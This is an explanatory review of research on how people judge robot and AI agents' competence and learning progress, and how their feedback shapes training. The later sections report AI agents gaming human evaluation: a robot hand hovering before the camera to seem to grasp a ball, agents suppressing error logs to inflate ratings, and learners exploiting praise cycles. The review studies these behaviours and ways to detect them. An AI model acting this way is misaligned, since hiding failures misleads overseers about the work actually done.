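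### Pauses and speed

*Expressive Robot Motion Timing* describes experiments in which a robot arm carried a cup from a table to a handover point. The arm always followed the same path, and only the timing changed. The researchers first asked 61 people to describe the robot in their own words, and many chose words such as "careful", "deliberate" or "hesitant". The researchers found it hard to separate answers like "deliberate", which suggests an able robot taking its time, from answers like "hesitant", which suggests a robot that doesn't know what to do.

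They then showed 40 people four videos of the arm moving fast or slow, with or without a pause. The pause made the arm seem less competent and less confident. Higher speed made it seem more confident but hardly more competent. The pause did not lengthen the movement overall, so lost time does not explain the lower ratings.

Slowing down did not always lower the arm's ratings. Another 40 people watched different patterns of speed, and gave the best ratings for competence, confidence and naturalness to an arm that started fast and then slowed. Several saw a reason for the change, commenting that the arm was slowing down to hand the object over more smoothly.

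Viewers said that a pausing arm looked as if it was "planning", unsure of something or trying to locate something. The researchers turned this into a formula for perceived confidence. The observer imagines that the robot starts with some degree of precision, τ₀, in its knowledge of the situation, and learns more as it goes, especially when it moves slowly or stops. It chooses its timing to keep down

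cost = kT + 1/τ_f,

where T is the time taken, τ_f is the precision at the end and k sets how much time matters. Suppose a stop would add 0.5 to the robot's precision. If the robot starts at 0.5, the stop cuts the second term from 2 to 1. If it starts at 1, the stop only cuts that term from 1 to 0.67. Stopping is worth three times as much to the less certain robot, so an observer who sees a stop has some reason to think that the robot was unsure.

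The formula's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the average confidence ratings, compared with about 0.3 when the researchers fitted it to random numbers. That is encouraging, but the formula had three adjustable values and only eight timings to predict. It also covers only confidence, and the researchers offered no equivalent for competence.

The reasoning makes sense for a robot that stops to look around. But the researchers had scripted the arm's pauses in the videos, so the lower competence ratings did not reflect a difference in ability.

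A later experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) used a small robot arm to move pieces in Geister, a board game in which players hide which of their pieces are good and which are bad. People rated the arm as more intelligent when it paused for 2 seconds before lifting a piece than when it paused for 0.2 seconds.

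Only ten people took part, and chance could easily explain the result. Tashiro and colleagues compared six altered movements with a standard one on seven ratings. That makes 42 comparisons, of which about two should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and two did in this part of the study. They report no correction for the number of tests. When the same ten people watched the movements on video, as in the earlier study, the effect on perceived intelligence disappeared.

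If the effect is real, the most likely explanation is the timing of the pause. A player of a strategy game may well stop to think before making a move, whereas someone halfway through handing over a cup has nothing left to decide. The standard movement in the Geister study was also slow, with long stops throughout, so the version with a short stop may have seemed odd by comparison. And the question was about intelligence rather than competence, and people often consider slow thinkers intelligent. A simple way to test whether timing matters would be to compare the same pause at the start and in the middle of one task.

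The Geister study also shows that the meaning of a pause can easily change. When Tashiro and colleagues asked people to move a piece in a way that showed they *wanted* to lose it, most paused longer before lifting it. When the robot paused in the same way, observers attributed intelligence to it.

### Smooth movement and good grammar

Smooth movement can also make a robot seem more alive. Castro-González, Admoni and Scassellati (2016), in *Effects of form and motion on judgments of social robots' animacy*, had people play noughts and crosses against Baxter, a large industrial robot. Its arm moved either in shallow arcs or in short segments at right angles to each other. Some players saw its head, torso and both arms, while others saw only one arm, with a curtain hiding the rest.

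Players who saw the robot's whole body rated its liveliness at 3.71 on a seven-point scale when it moved smoothly and 2.27 when it moved mechanically. For players who saw only the arm, the type of movement made no difference. Each group had only seven to nine people, and the evidence that the effect of movement depended on how much of the body was visible fell slightly short of statistical significance.

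Castro-González and colleagues didn't ask about competence, so their study supports fluency bias only indirectly. The robot chose its moves by the same rules whether its arm moved smoothly or mechanically. It won if it could, blocked the player if it had to and otherwise picked a square at random. Players generally liked the smooth movements better, but these were also quicker and more direct, so players may have been responding partly to real efficiency. Smoothness had no effect on trust, but cheating did. An arm that moved mechanically and once put its own piece on top of the player's scored 2.32 for trustworthiness, against 4.50 for one that moved the same way but always played fair.

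*What Am I?* (Ali, Green and Iqbal, 2024) is a more direct test. It varied how well a robot spoke separately from how well it did its job. A small humanoid robot described an animal to each of 60 people, who guessed the animal from a list of animals and their characteristics. The competent robot confirmed correct guesses. The incompetent one rejected them and named the wrong animal. Half of the robots spoke correct English, and the other half made grammatical mistakes such as asking "What I am?" After three rounds, people rated the robot from 1 to 5.

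| Robot | Intelligence | Reliability | Verbal competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good grammar, right answers | 4.07 | 3.87 | 4.53 |
| Good grammar, wrong answers | 3.27 | 3.20 | 4.60 |
| Poor grammar, right answers | 3.40 | 3.73 | 2.67 |
| Poor grammar, wrong answers | 1.93 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

The players had the animals' characteristics in front of them, so they could see that the robot in the second row was wrong, yet on average they rated it slightly above the middle of the scale for reliability. Good grammar added almost one and a half points to the perceived reliability of a robot that gave wrong answers, but barely affected the rating of one that gave right answers. The sizes of these differences are imprecise because each group had only 15 people and ratings varied widely. Still, grammar clearly affected judgements of qualities unrelated to it.

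The bias was weaker for some questions than for others. When Ali and colleagues asked whether the robot was a good teammate or had met expectations, the robot that gave wrong answers in good grammar did not score statistically higher than the worst robot. Right answers still gave a statistically reliable advantage. People may focus on what the robot got done when they are asked about working with it.

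### Movements chosen to look competent

Once researchers know which cues people use, they can design robots to produce them. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of a robot guiding people through a virtual warehouse and those people's ratings of how competently it navigated. The paper models what causes a high or low rating, based on whether the robot turned towards its goal, how much it turned in total, which way it faced at the start and whether it got closer.

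The model correctly predicted whether a rating would be high or low about 84% of the time, without any information about walls or other pedestrians. When it predicted a low rating, a search program looked for a small change in movement that should produce a high one. Diehl and colleagues made videos of the changed movements and showed them, along with the originals, to 40 people online. The average competence rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5. A second group of 40 saw cases in which the model had wrongly predicted a low rating, and the changes raised their average rating from 2.69 to 3.42.

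The percentage depends on the lowest mark being 1, so it is less precise than it sounds. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same answers would have given a rise of 170%. The rise of 1.6 points is still large, but the raters were watching from above and guessing what the follower thought of the robot, rather than following it themselves.

Diehl and colleagues made the changed robot move straight towards its goal without accounting for obstacles, and in one of the 20 scenes it headed for a wall. The pedestrians and the follower moved as they had in the original recording, so nobody could get in its way, and in some scenes the follower fell further and further behind.

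The 83% measures an improvement in how competent the robot looked, not in how often it would reach its goal. Heading for the goal often reflects good navigation, and a robot that spins on the spot probably deserves its low rating. But the distinction matters more when a program selects the movements than when people happen to see them, because a program searching for highly rated movements will keep one that looks good whether or not it works.

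Diehl and colleagues suggest connecting their model to a motion planner that accounts for obstacles. That would be a better test, especially if the researchers also counted arrivals and collisions.

### When caution looks like ability

Outcomes can also mislead observers if the agent chooses which tasks to attempt. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, created four simulated drones that searched for targets. Two were highly capable and two were not, and within each pair one took risks and the other avoided them. The highly capable drones always succeeded in clear weather, 83% of the time in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. The less capable ones succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms.

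On each search, the drone chose between two places that differed in weather and number of targets. A weak drone that stayed in clear weather could therefore succeed as often as a strong one that flew into thunderstorms. A weak drone and a strong one were also hard to tell apart when both were cautious, because both kept to conditions in which even the weak one did fairly well.

Xie and colleagues told 200 people that a robot was choosing where a drone flew, and another 200 that a human player was. The same software made the choices for both groups. Each person saw one drone make five searches, judged it on two further tasks without seeing the results, and then picked one of four descriptions of it. Of those who saw the weak, cautious drone, 22.5% in the group told about a robot wrongly described it as highly capable and cautious. In the group told about a human, 52.5% made the same mistake,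 and only 25% picked the right description.

Only 10% of the robot group and 5% of the human group made the opposite mistake of taking the strong, cautious drone for the weak one. Xie and colleagues point out that the weak drone's safe choices brought it more successes, and that nobody saw a second drone to compare it with. They leave open why the people who expected a human player did so much worse. Perhaps these people were more inclined to see caution as a sensible choice than as a way of coping with a weak machine.

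The success rates show how hard it was to tell a strong drone from a weak one. If an observer knows those rates and initially considers the two equally likely, one success in clear weather raises the probability that the drone is strong to 60%, and three in a row raise it to only 78%. A single success in a thunderstorm would prove that the drone is strong, because the weak drone never succeeds in one, but a cautious drone rarely enters a thunderstorm. To find out how capable the drone is, the observer has to send it into bad weather, or at least find a run in which it had no easy option.

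People considered a drone's apparent attitude to risk as well as its ability when they decided whether to hand over control. Those who preferred risky searches were more willing to trust a drone they thought liked risk, and those who preferred safe searches were less willing. Xie and colleagues found that adding perceived ability and attitude to risk to ratings of overall trust improved predictions of these decisions. It is therefore worth asking observers separately whether the agent could have done the harder task and whether it would have tried.

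### Showing what the agent could not do

Failure can be just as ambiguous. If a robot holds a cup but does not lift it, the cup may be too heavy, or the robot may be broken, not know how to lift a cup, or be waiting for permission. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements to help observers work out what a stuck robot was trying to do and why it could not.

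Their method keeps the robot's hand where it got stuck and uses the rest of the body to copy what the hand would have done. A robot that cannot lift a cup raises its elbow, and one that cannot push a shelf leans its whole body towards it. To find such a movement, a computer minimises a cost made up of terms like this one for the elbow, the shoulder and the base:

−‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖ (cos θ)^k.

Here v₁ is the movement of that body part, v₂ is the movement the hand should have made, and θ is the angle between them. Larger movements in the right direction lower the cost, and a higher k makes direction matter more. Kwon and colleagues set k at 3 for the movements they tested. With that value, a movement 30 degrees off course counts for about 65% as much as one of the same size in the right direction, and one 60 degrees off counts for an eighth as much. Another term raises the cost when the motion is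 jerky.

The researchers showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half of them saw the robot make the new movements three times. The other half saw it go back and repeat the failed action three times, as earlier researchers had recommended. Viewers then ranked four possible goals, and 95% of those who saw the new movements put the right one first, compared with 60% of the others. The cause of the failure was harder to identify. Out of five possible causes, the correct one ranked about second on average among viewers who saw the new movements and about third among the others. One of the other options was that the robot was not strong enough, which is very hard to distinguish from the cup being too heavy.

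Kwon and colleagues then showed viewers both versions. Viewers found the robot with the new movements more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to work with it in future. But neither robot had lifted the cup, so if "trustworthy" meant more likely to succeed, the higher rating was a mistake. The rating is easier to defend if "trustworthy" meant that people would know when the robot needed help, and viewers did say that they wanted to help it more. Asking viewers which other objects each robot could lift would show whether the new movements helped them judge the robot's ability or only raised their opinion of it.

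The method only covers failures in which the hand cannot move any further, and it requires the robot to detect that it has failed. A robot that picks up the wrong cup without detecting the mistake will not express any incapability.

### From one good performance to general ability

People who judge an agent's competence usually want to know about tasks they haven't watched. After the five searches, Xie and colleagues asked people to rate the same drone's ability at two other tasks, without seeing how it did on either. Mapping needed the same skill at taking photographs in bad weather, while putting out fires needed a different skill. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings differed from those for searching by an average of 0.14 for mapping and 0.17 for fire-fighting. The gap between these averages was statistically reliable but small, so people allowed only a little for the change of skill.

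It is sensible to judge a person's abilities from their success at one task, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve difficult math problems can almost certainly describe a simple picture correctly. Observers who expect an artificial agent's abilities to go together in the same way will assume that success on a hard task guarantees success on an easy one. They may also assume that an agent that has done something once can do it again with slightly different details.

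With a language model, the second assumption can fail when only the wording of a request changes. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested a model on several versions of each question, usually seven to ten, that all had the same meaning. It called the model's ability reliable if the model answered every version correctly, brittle if it answered only some correctly, and absent if it answered none correctly. In most of these tests, the model always chose its most probable next word, so a brittle result came from the wording and not from chance.

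An observer who has watched an agent succeed once knows only that it has some ability. The usual rating scales do little to show how limited that knowledge is, because nobody can check whether 3.27 out of 5 is the correct rating for a robot's intelligence. A better question is how many of the next ten attempts will succeed if the cup, the weather or the wording changes slightly each time. Researchers can then compare the observer's answer with what the agent does.

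## Asking whether the agent is learning

Someone who trains an agent by watching it has to judge both how capable it is now and whether it is improving, because whether they think it is improving affects whether they praise it, correct it or leave it alone. Perceived learning progress is how far an observer believes an agent has learned its task, as opposed to its measured improvement.

### How a reinforcement learner improves

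A reinforcement learner tries an action, receives a reward and adjusts its policy so that it takes well-rewarded actions more often. The figure on the frozen lake and the cleaning robot in the experiments by Hilpert and colleagues both used a simple method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with one number for each action on each tile. The number Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and then makes the best choices it knows. After each step, the program updates one number:

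Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the table for s′. The size of each update depends on α, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose every number starts at zero, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the exit is worth one point. The first time the robot steps into the exit, the number for that step rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time it reaches the tile beside the exit, the number for the step that took it there rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Over many runs, the increases spread backwards from the exit. But after the first success, the robot behaves as before on every tile except the one beside the exit, so a viewer would probably see no improvement even though the robot had learned something.

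The agent also has to try actions that don't look best so far, or it may never find better ones. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a common rule in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest number. If ε is 0.2 and the random pick covers all four directions, the robot departs from its best action 15% of the time. Even a robot with a perfect table would complete a 14-move route without a wrong step on only about 10% of its runs.

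A viewer who doesn't know that some of a robot's actions are random may well think it is confused or has gone to look at something. Some designers therefore turn the randomness off. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) had an agent in the video game Minecraft always take its most probable action, although the theory behind their method called for random draws. They thought human trainers would struggle to judge a mixture of actions.

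### What viewers think is going on inside

Hilpert and colleagues interviewed nine people about the frozen lake for about 45 minutes each. Five were students with some exposure to reinforcement learning. The interviewees imagined being the agent's teacher, though they could not intervene, and talked aloud as they watched. The researchers asked what was going on in "the brain of the agent" and why it was doing what it did.

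The researchers found four common themes in the 264 statements from the interviews. The last column of this table describes what the program was doing.

| Theme | Mentions | Example | In the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 23 | "The agent wants to explore and understand the environment" | Some moves are random |
| Knowledge | 36 | "he knows exactly which tiles to not step onto, because he memorized it" | One number for each action on each tile |
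| Decision making | 50 | "thinks whether he can take the third" row | Picks the action with the highest number |
| Learning mechanisms | 18 | "realized it was not a mistake" | Changes one number after each step |

The four counts add up to 127, less than half of the 264 statements, perhaps because the researchers merged statements with the same meaning. The counts show roughly which ideas were common, but not each theme's share of the statements.

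One interviewee said that the agent was "just mapping certain actions to certain states", which is almost exactly right. In most of the published examples, interviewees credited the agent with more. The researchers suspected that they had encouraged this by asking about a brain and showing a figure that looked like a small person.

For the questionnaire study, the researchers replaced the figure with a cone-shaped cleaning robot and dropped the word "brain". They also added the robot arm that pushes a box of medicine. The arm learned with neural networks instead of a table. The 34 viewers read a short introduction to reinforcement learning and the explanation of each robot's reward. The researchers cut the videos into clips partly because interviewees who watched short clips had said more. After every clip, viewers answered an open question on each of the four themes. The researchers divided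 the 816 answers into 1,105 statements.

The viewers still described planning, memory and human concerns. One thought the cleaning robot was "Calculating the right path where the dirt is", and another thought it had divided the room into four quadrants and learned where the obstacles were in each. The arm's reward depended only on the distances between its hand, the box and the target, with a bonus of 1,000 points when the box reached the target. Yet one viewer said its aim was to "safely place it across the table for the patient", who appeared only in the story told to viewers. Viewers explained the robot's learning by machine learning or reinforcement learning in only eight cases, although all of them had just read about it.

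So telling people the reward does not stop them from adding to it. It is harder to say how much they would add unprompted, because the new questions also assumed that the robot had goals and knowledge and made decisions. Some viewers rejected some of these assumptions and wrote, for example, that they didn't think the robot was making decisions at all. Hilpert and colleagues also think the second study confirms the four themes, which viewers rated as relevant at every stage. That is weak confirmation, because the questionnaire asked about each theme in turn.

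An observer can test the claim "it knows where the vases are" in the same way as a claim about the robot's goal, by moving something and watching again. If someone put a vase in its usual path, a robot that had a map and could plan would go around the vase as soon as it detected it. The cleaning robot's table would still favour the old step until further runs changed that. A trainer who believes the robot has a map will probably think it has become careless or forgotten what it knew.

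### What viewers get right

The same viewers judged progress much better than they explained it. Their ratings matched the shape of the real learning curves, including which robot was learning faster at each stage. This is probably because they could see progress in the vanishing dirt patches, which the researchers had added as milestones, but could not see whether the robot used a map or a table.

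The difference between the two robots is better evidence than rising ratings alone, which would prove little because anyone who watches early, middle and late clips of a robot in training will expect it to improve. That expectation would have raised both sets of ratings in the same way.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compared ratings with real progress more directly. In the study, 37 people tried to train a virtual dog to follow a path to a house over eight "days" of a few steps each. The dog's movements were preset, so the training had no effect, though nobody rated the dog as completely unresponsive. The dog moved at random on the first two days, made 45% of its moves at random on the third and 10% on the fourth and fifth, and made no mistakes on the sixth and seventh. At the end of each day, people rated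 its ability and, from the second day, how much it had improved since the day before.

Ratings of ability correlated at 0.95 with the dog's real ability, and ratings of improvement at only 0.44 with its real improvement. But a person who ignored the dog and raised their ability rating by the same amount every day would have scored about 0.92 over those seven days. This method would not work for improvement, because nearly all of it came on the third and fourth days. The 0.44 correlation is therefore better evidence that people were following what the dog did, though only roughly. Another 41 people trained a dog on a slightly different schedule, with very similar results.

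Ho and colleagues suggest that people may need to see more actions to judge improvement than to judge ability. This makes sense because an observer who is unsure of the dog's ability on each of two days will be even less sure of the difference between them. Observers also saw at most six steps per day.

How a learner behaves can also affect these judgements. In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, 167 people watched a robot practise a physical task and imagined that they had taught it. Where the robot looked, how fast its arm moved and how it paused all changed people's impressions of qualities such as its confidence and eagerness to learn. Programmers can add any of these behaviours to a robot, whether or not it is learning.

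### Feedback depends on what the learner did before

Beliefs about learning matter because teachers act on them. After each clip, the 34 viewers were also asked how they would help the robot learn, and *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analysed their 204 answers. Some viewers judged the robot by how well it did the task, and one complained that the arm failed even to touch the box. Others compared the robot with its own earlier performance and commented that its aim had improved a lot. One teacher could therefore criticise the robot for a clumsy push while another encouraged it.

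Many viewers wanted to tell the robot things, such as where the dirt and the vases were. This fits their belief that it had knowledge, but a Q-learning table cannot store such statements. Others would have said nothing because they wanted to let the robot work things out for itself, had run out of ideas, or thought it had mastered the task.

Those answers were about imaginary teaching, but MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, measured what people do when they give feedback. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest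 permitted route.

Each dog behaved according to its label for two runs, then took the detour on the third. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (a treat), and the researchers compared ratings of the first step of the third run.

| The dog's first two runs | Mean rating of the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

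People tended to reward the detour if the dog had previously behaved badly and punish it otherwise. Such feedback is policy-dependent: it reflects how an action compares with what the learner usually does, as well as whether the action is right. If people had judged only how far the dog fell short of its own standard, they should have rated the good dog most harshly, because the detour was worse than its usual behavior. They did not, but the difference between the good and alright dogs was not statistically reliable.

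MacGlashan and colleagues also describe a pattern they call diminishing returns, in which a trainer gradually praises a good action less as the learner adopts it. Earlier studies had found that praise tapers off during training, but tired trainers would also praise less over time. People rewarded a step from one dog and punished the same step from another, which tiredness can't explain.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning already contains a quantity that behaves like this, called the advantage:

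A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the total reward to expect from situation s if the agent follows its current policy. Suppose that three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. If the agent nearly always picks the worst, V is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of +5. Once the agent nearly always picks the best, V is about 10 and the same middle action has an advantage of −5. The advantage of the best action shrinks from 10 towards 0 as the agent learns to choose it, which gives diminishing returns.

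### When praise leads a learner in circles

An algorithm can also use praise differently from how the trainer meant it. A standard reinforcement learner treats feedback as a quantity to collect, but Ho and colleagues argue that people use it to tell the learner whether an action was right.

Both kinds of learner would press a single lever again after being praised for pressing it, but they can behave differently when a task takes several steps. Suppose the cleaning robot is three tiles from the exit, and its teacher gives it 1 point for each step towards the exit and takes away 0.5 for each step back. If the robot goes straight to the exit, it earns 3 points and the run ends. If it steps forward and then back, it gains 0.5 points and returns to where it started, so it can do the same again. After 14 steps of this it has 3.5 points, more than it would have earned by going straight to the exit,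 and it can still leave later.

This is a positive reward cycle, a series of actions that returns the agent to its starting point with a net gain. If the teacher stops the run after 13 steps, the best plan is to go back and forth for ten steps and then leave, which earns 5.5 points in total. If there is no step limit and later rewards count in full, the robot does best by never leaving.

The teacher can remove the cycle by taking away a full point for each step back. Going forward and back then earns nothing, as in the corridor where the bonuses and penalties cancelled out. Rewarding only the robot's arrival also works, but then the robot gets no guidance along the way.

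To see whether people create such cycles, Ho and colleagues showed 39 people 24 different dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house, and the other four tiles were garden. Each dog took one step, and together the 24 steps covered every possible move. People responded to each step with anything from a shock (scored as −1) to treats (scored as +1).

Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle. A dog that walked most of the path, cut back through the garden and returned to the start would have earned 1.20 points on average. Thirty-five people said a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing, so they did not seem to think the scoldings would outweigh the praise. Sixteen people rewarded almost any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could have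 kept earning praise by walking back and forth.

These people might have noticed the problem if a dog had exploited their feedback. In three further experiments, with 180 people each, people taught real algorithms that responded to their feedback. Four of the six algorithms were designed to maximise reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence of the behaviour the teacher wanted. All six learned to stay on the path. People easily taught the two evidence-based algorithms to go into the house, but often failed with the four reward-maximising ones, which kept walking along the path for more praise.

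A simulated teacher that rewarded arrival highly and punished steps backwards taught all six algorithms, so the task itself was learnable. With human teachers, the algorithms that were better at collecting reward were less likely to learn what the teacher wanted. The teachers did not cut their praise when a learner exploited it, and in one experiment they gave slightly more to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

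Diminishing returns can eventually weaken a cycle. When a pre-programmed dog performed perfectly for seven days, the average reward for the long round trip fell to 0.19, which was no longer clearly above zero. But people still praised the correct steps along the path, and an agent seeking reward would have found the cycle long before then.

### Fitting the algorithm to the teacher

These people taught in a reasonable way. A child who hears "good" after a correct step normally understands that the step was correct, and doesn't go back to hear it again. People think about punishment in much the same way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one. On this view, the problem is that the algorithm misinterprets ordinary teaching, and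 it's easier to change the algorithm than the teachers.

One remedy is to have the algorithm consider only the next reward, so that it will not accept a penalty now to earn praise later. TAMER, an earlier method for learning from human feedback, works this way. But Ho and colleagues point out that such a short horizon also prevents a learner from applying what it has learned to later actions.

Their two successful algorithms used Bayes' rule, much as an observer does when inferring a goal:

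P(target policy | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target policy) × P(target policy).

Praise for a step makes every target policy that includes the step more probable. The learner does not add up praise as points, so it gains nothing by repeating the step to get more.

MacGlashan and colleagues took a different approach with an algorithm called COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Praise makes the action just taken more probable, criticism makes it less probable, and silence changes nothing. They used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot with a camera five behaviours, such as following a ball and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. Each took less than two minutes to teach. They also tried TAMER, which learned only the three simplest behaviours and tended to forget old ones as it learned new ones.

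They traced the forgetting to how TAMER interprets praise. They first taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving many quick rewards, and then to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were present, it correctly stayed still. They then rewarded it once for doing so, and it moved forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying still. Trainers tend to praise less as the robot improves, so they could undo their own work in this way.

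COACH's success on the robot warrants some caution because the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm would respond. Arumugam and colleagues later extended the method to neural networks. Their Minecraft agent learned tasks from raw screen images with only 10 to 15 minutes of live human feedback.

The two approaches can handle the same praise differently. When a dog that used to trample the green tiles takes the detour and gets a treat, the Bayesian learner infers that the detour is probably what the teacher wants. COACH only makes the dog more likely to take the detour, and can adjust again if the teacher later criticises the detour. Since people praise both correct steps and mere improvements, neither interpretation will always be right.

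COACH also depends on the trainer's judgement of how much the agent has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that COACH settles on a policy that is at least locally the best if the feedback matches the advantage. To give exactly this feedback, a trainer would have to know the agent's policy, but in practice they can only estimate it by watching. If they decide too early that the agent has mastered the task, they will stop giving feedback, and COACH will not correct any remaining mistakes.

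## Choosing what the observer sees

An observer can judge only what they see and hear. When an agent is recorded, someone decides where to put the camera, how long each clip lasts, how fast it plays, whether it has sound and which runs to include. Any of these choices can lead the observer into a mistake or prevent one.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Some of the evaluators, who saw a flat picture from one side, approved.

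The robot could have learned to hover its hand in front of the ball without any representation of the camera. Early in training, its hand probably passed in front of the ball by chance. If the evaluators preferred that clip, training made similar movements more likely. Hovering in front of a ball is also much easier than gripping it.

The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. They did not change the robot or the instructions. A second camera would probably have worked too, but either fix requires someone to notice first that the hand is empty.

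Some things cannot be seen from any angle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method behind these robots. The usual rewards for its simulated tasks include a penalty for large torques, or turning the joints with great force. Viewers cannot see torque, so the researchers dropped the penalty. That was reasonable in an experiment comparing human feedback with a known reward. But the owner of a real robot has to pay for worn-out motors, so they would need to display the torque on the screen or measure it separately.

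### Approval for how things look

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when people reward an agent after seeing only part of what it did. In their model, the observer forms a belief about what happened and rates the run by the return they expect given that belief. If G is the true return and G_obs is the return the observer expects, the observer can make two kinds of error:

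overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

Training on the observer's ratings raises the average of G_obs, whether or not G also rises. An agent can therefore gain approval by hiding its failures, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Their definition doesn't require intent to deceive, only that observers overestimate the agent by more than they would overestimate the best possible agent, and that it looks better to them as a result.

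An agent can also gain approval by diverting effort from its work to proving that it has worked. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student's weekly hour-long meeting with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If they spend the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor is better informed but the project suffers.

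Suppose that no policy both looks best and is truly best. Lang and colleagues proved that the policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that the same events always produce the same view. This policy has a higher average G_obs than the truly best one but a lower average G, so its average G_obs − G must be higher. That average equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so observers must overestimate the policy more, underestimate it less, or both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a minimum size for the errors, which must favour the worse policy by at least as much as it loses in true return.

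In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software while a person reads the log, and the agent can suppress error messages. A failed installation is worth −5 points, or −6 if the agent also hides the error. If the log shows no sign of an installation, the observer assigns probability p to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes the agent never tried, which is worth 0. The observer therefore rates this log at −6p, compared with −5 for a visible failure. Hiding the error gets the agent a higher rating whenever p is below 5/6, or about 83%.

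Making the observer more suspicious does not always help. In another example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces pages that the observer would rather not read. A suspicious observer rewards the agent for the long log. A trusting observer accepts an empty log, but the agent can also produce one by skipping the installation, which avoids any risk of an error message. As long as observers rate a visible error below an empty log, installing correctly without detailed logging is never the agent's best choice, however trusting they are. A one-line message confirming success would solve this problem.

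Another remedy is to take the observer's limited view into account during training. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated observers in four versions of these examples. Standard training never found the best policy. An algorithm that knew the observer's beliefs found it in three of the four, though they consider one of those successes luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not error messages are suppressed, so the algorithm could not learn from the ratings what the observer thought of suppressing them.

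Real observers do not hold beliefs about every detail of a run. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore propose modelling their beliefs about broader features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If designers know that an evaluator believed it did, they can attribute the evaluator's approval to grasping instead of hovering. The proposal is theoretical, and it is hard to know what the evaluator believed. Designers could start by asking evaluators what they think happened, as well as which clip they prefer, which would take little extra effort.

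*RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after people have seen the outcome, or a simulation of it, because they are less uncertain about the past than about the future. An evaluator who saw the robot's arm rise without the ball would not have been fooled. Li and colleagues instead train a second model to read the whole trajectory and report deception, and use a separate checker to test its claims. In their experiments, this reduced deception by language-model agents. Such methods are needed because, as *DecepEval* (2026) found, incentives can make partial progress look like completion when people see only an agent's final report.

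An agent can interfere with what people see without doing harm. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant may do so to communicate something only it knows, though the interference can destroy other useful information.

### Length, speed and sound

Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and people usually took three to five seconds to compare a pair. Single frames were much less useful. The agent learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true.

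That rule saves people time, but the clip may not contain what they need. If a bad move takes ten seconds to cause trouble, a two-second clip may show the move or the trouble but not both. In the video game Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips were hard to judge.

Cutting a longer recording into clips can also change how much observers say about it. In the frozen-lake interviews, Hilpert and colleagues showed some people two full-length videos and others the same material in six clips. Those who saw the clips made about three times as many statements. There were only nine interviewees, so one or two talkative people could account for much of the difference. Having more statements helps a researcher who wants to know what observers think, but the statements may not be more accurate.

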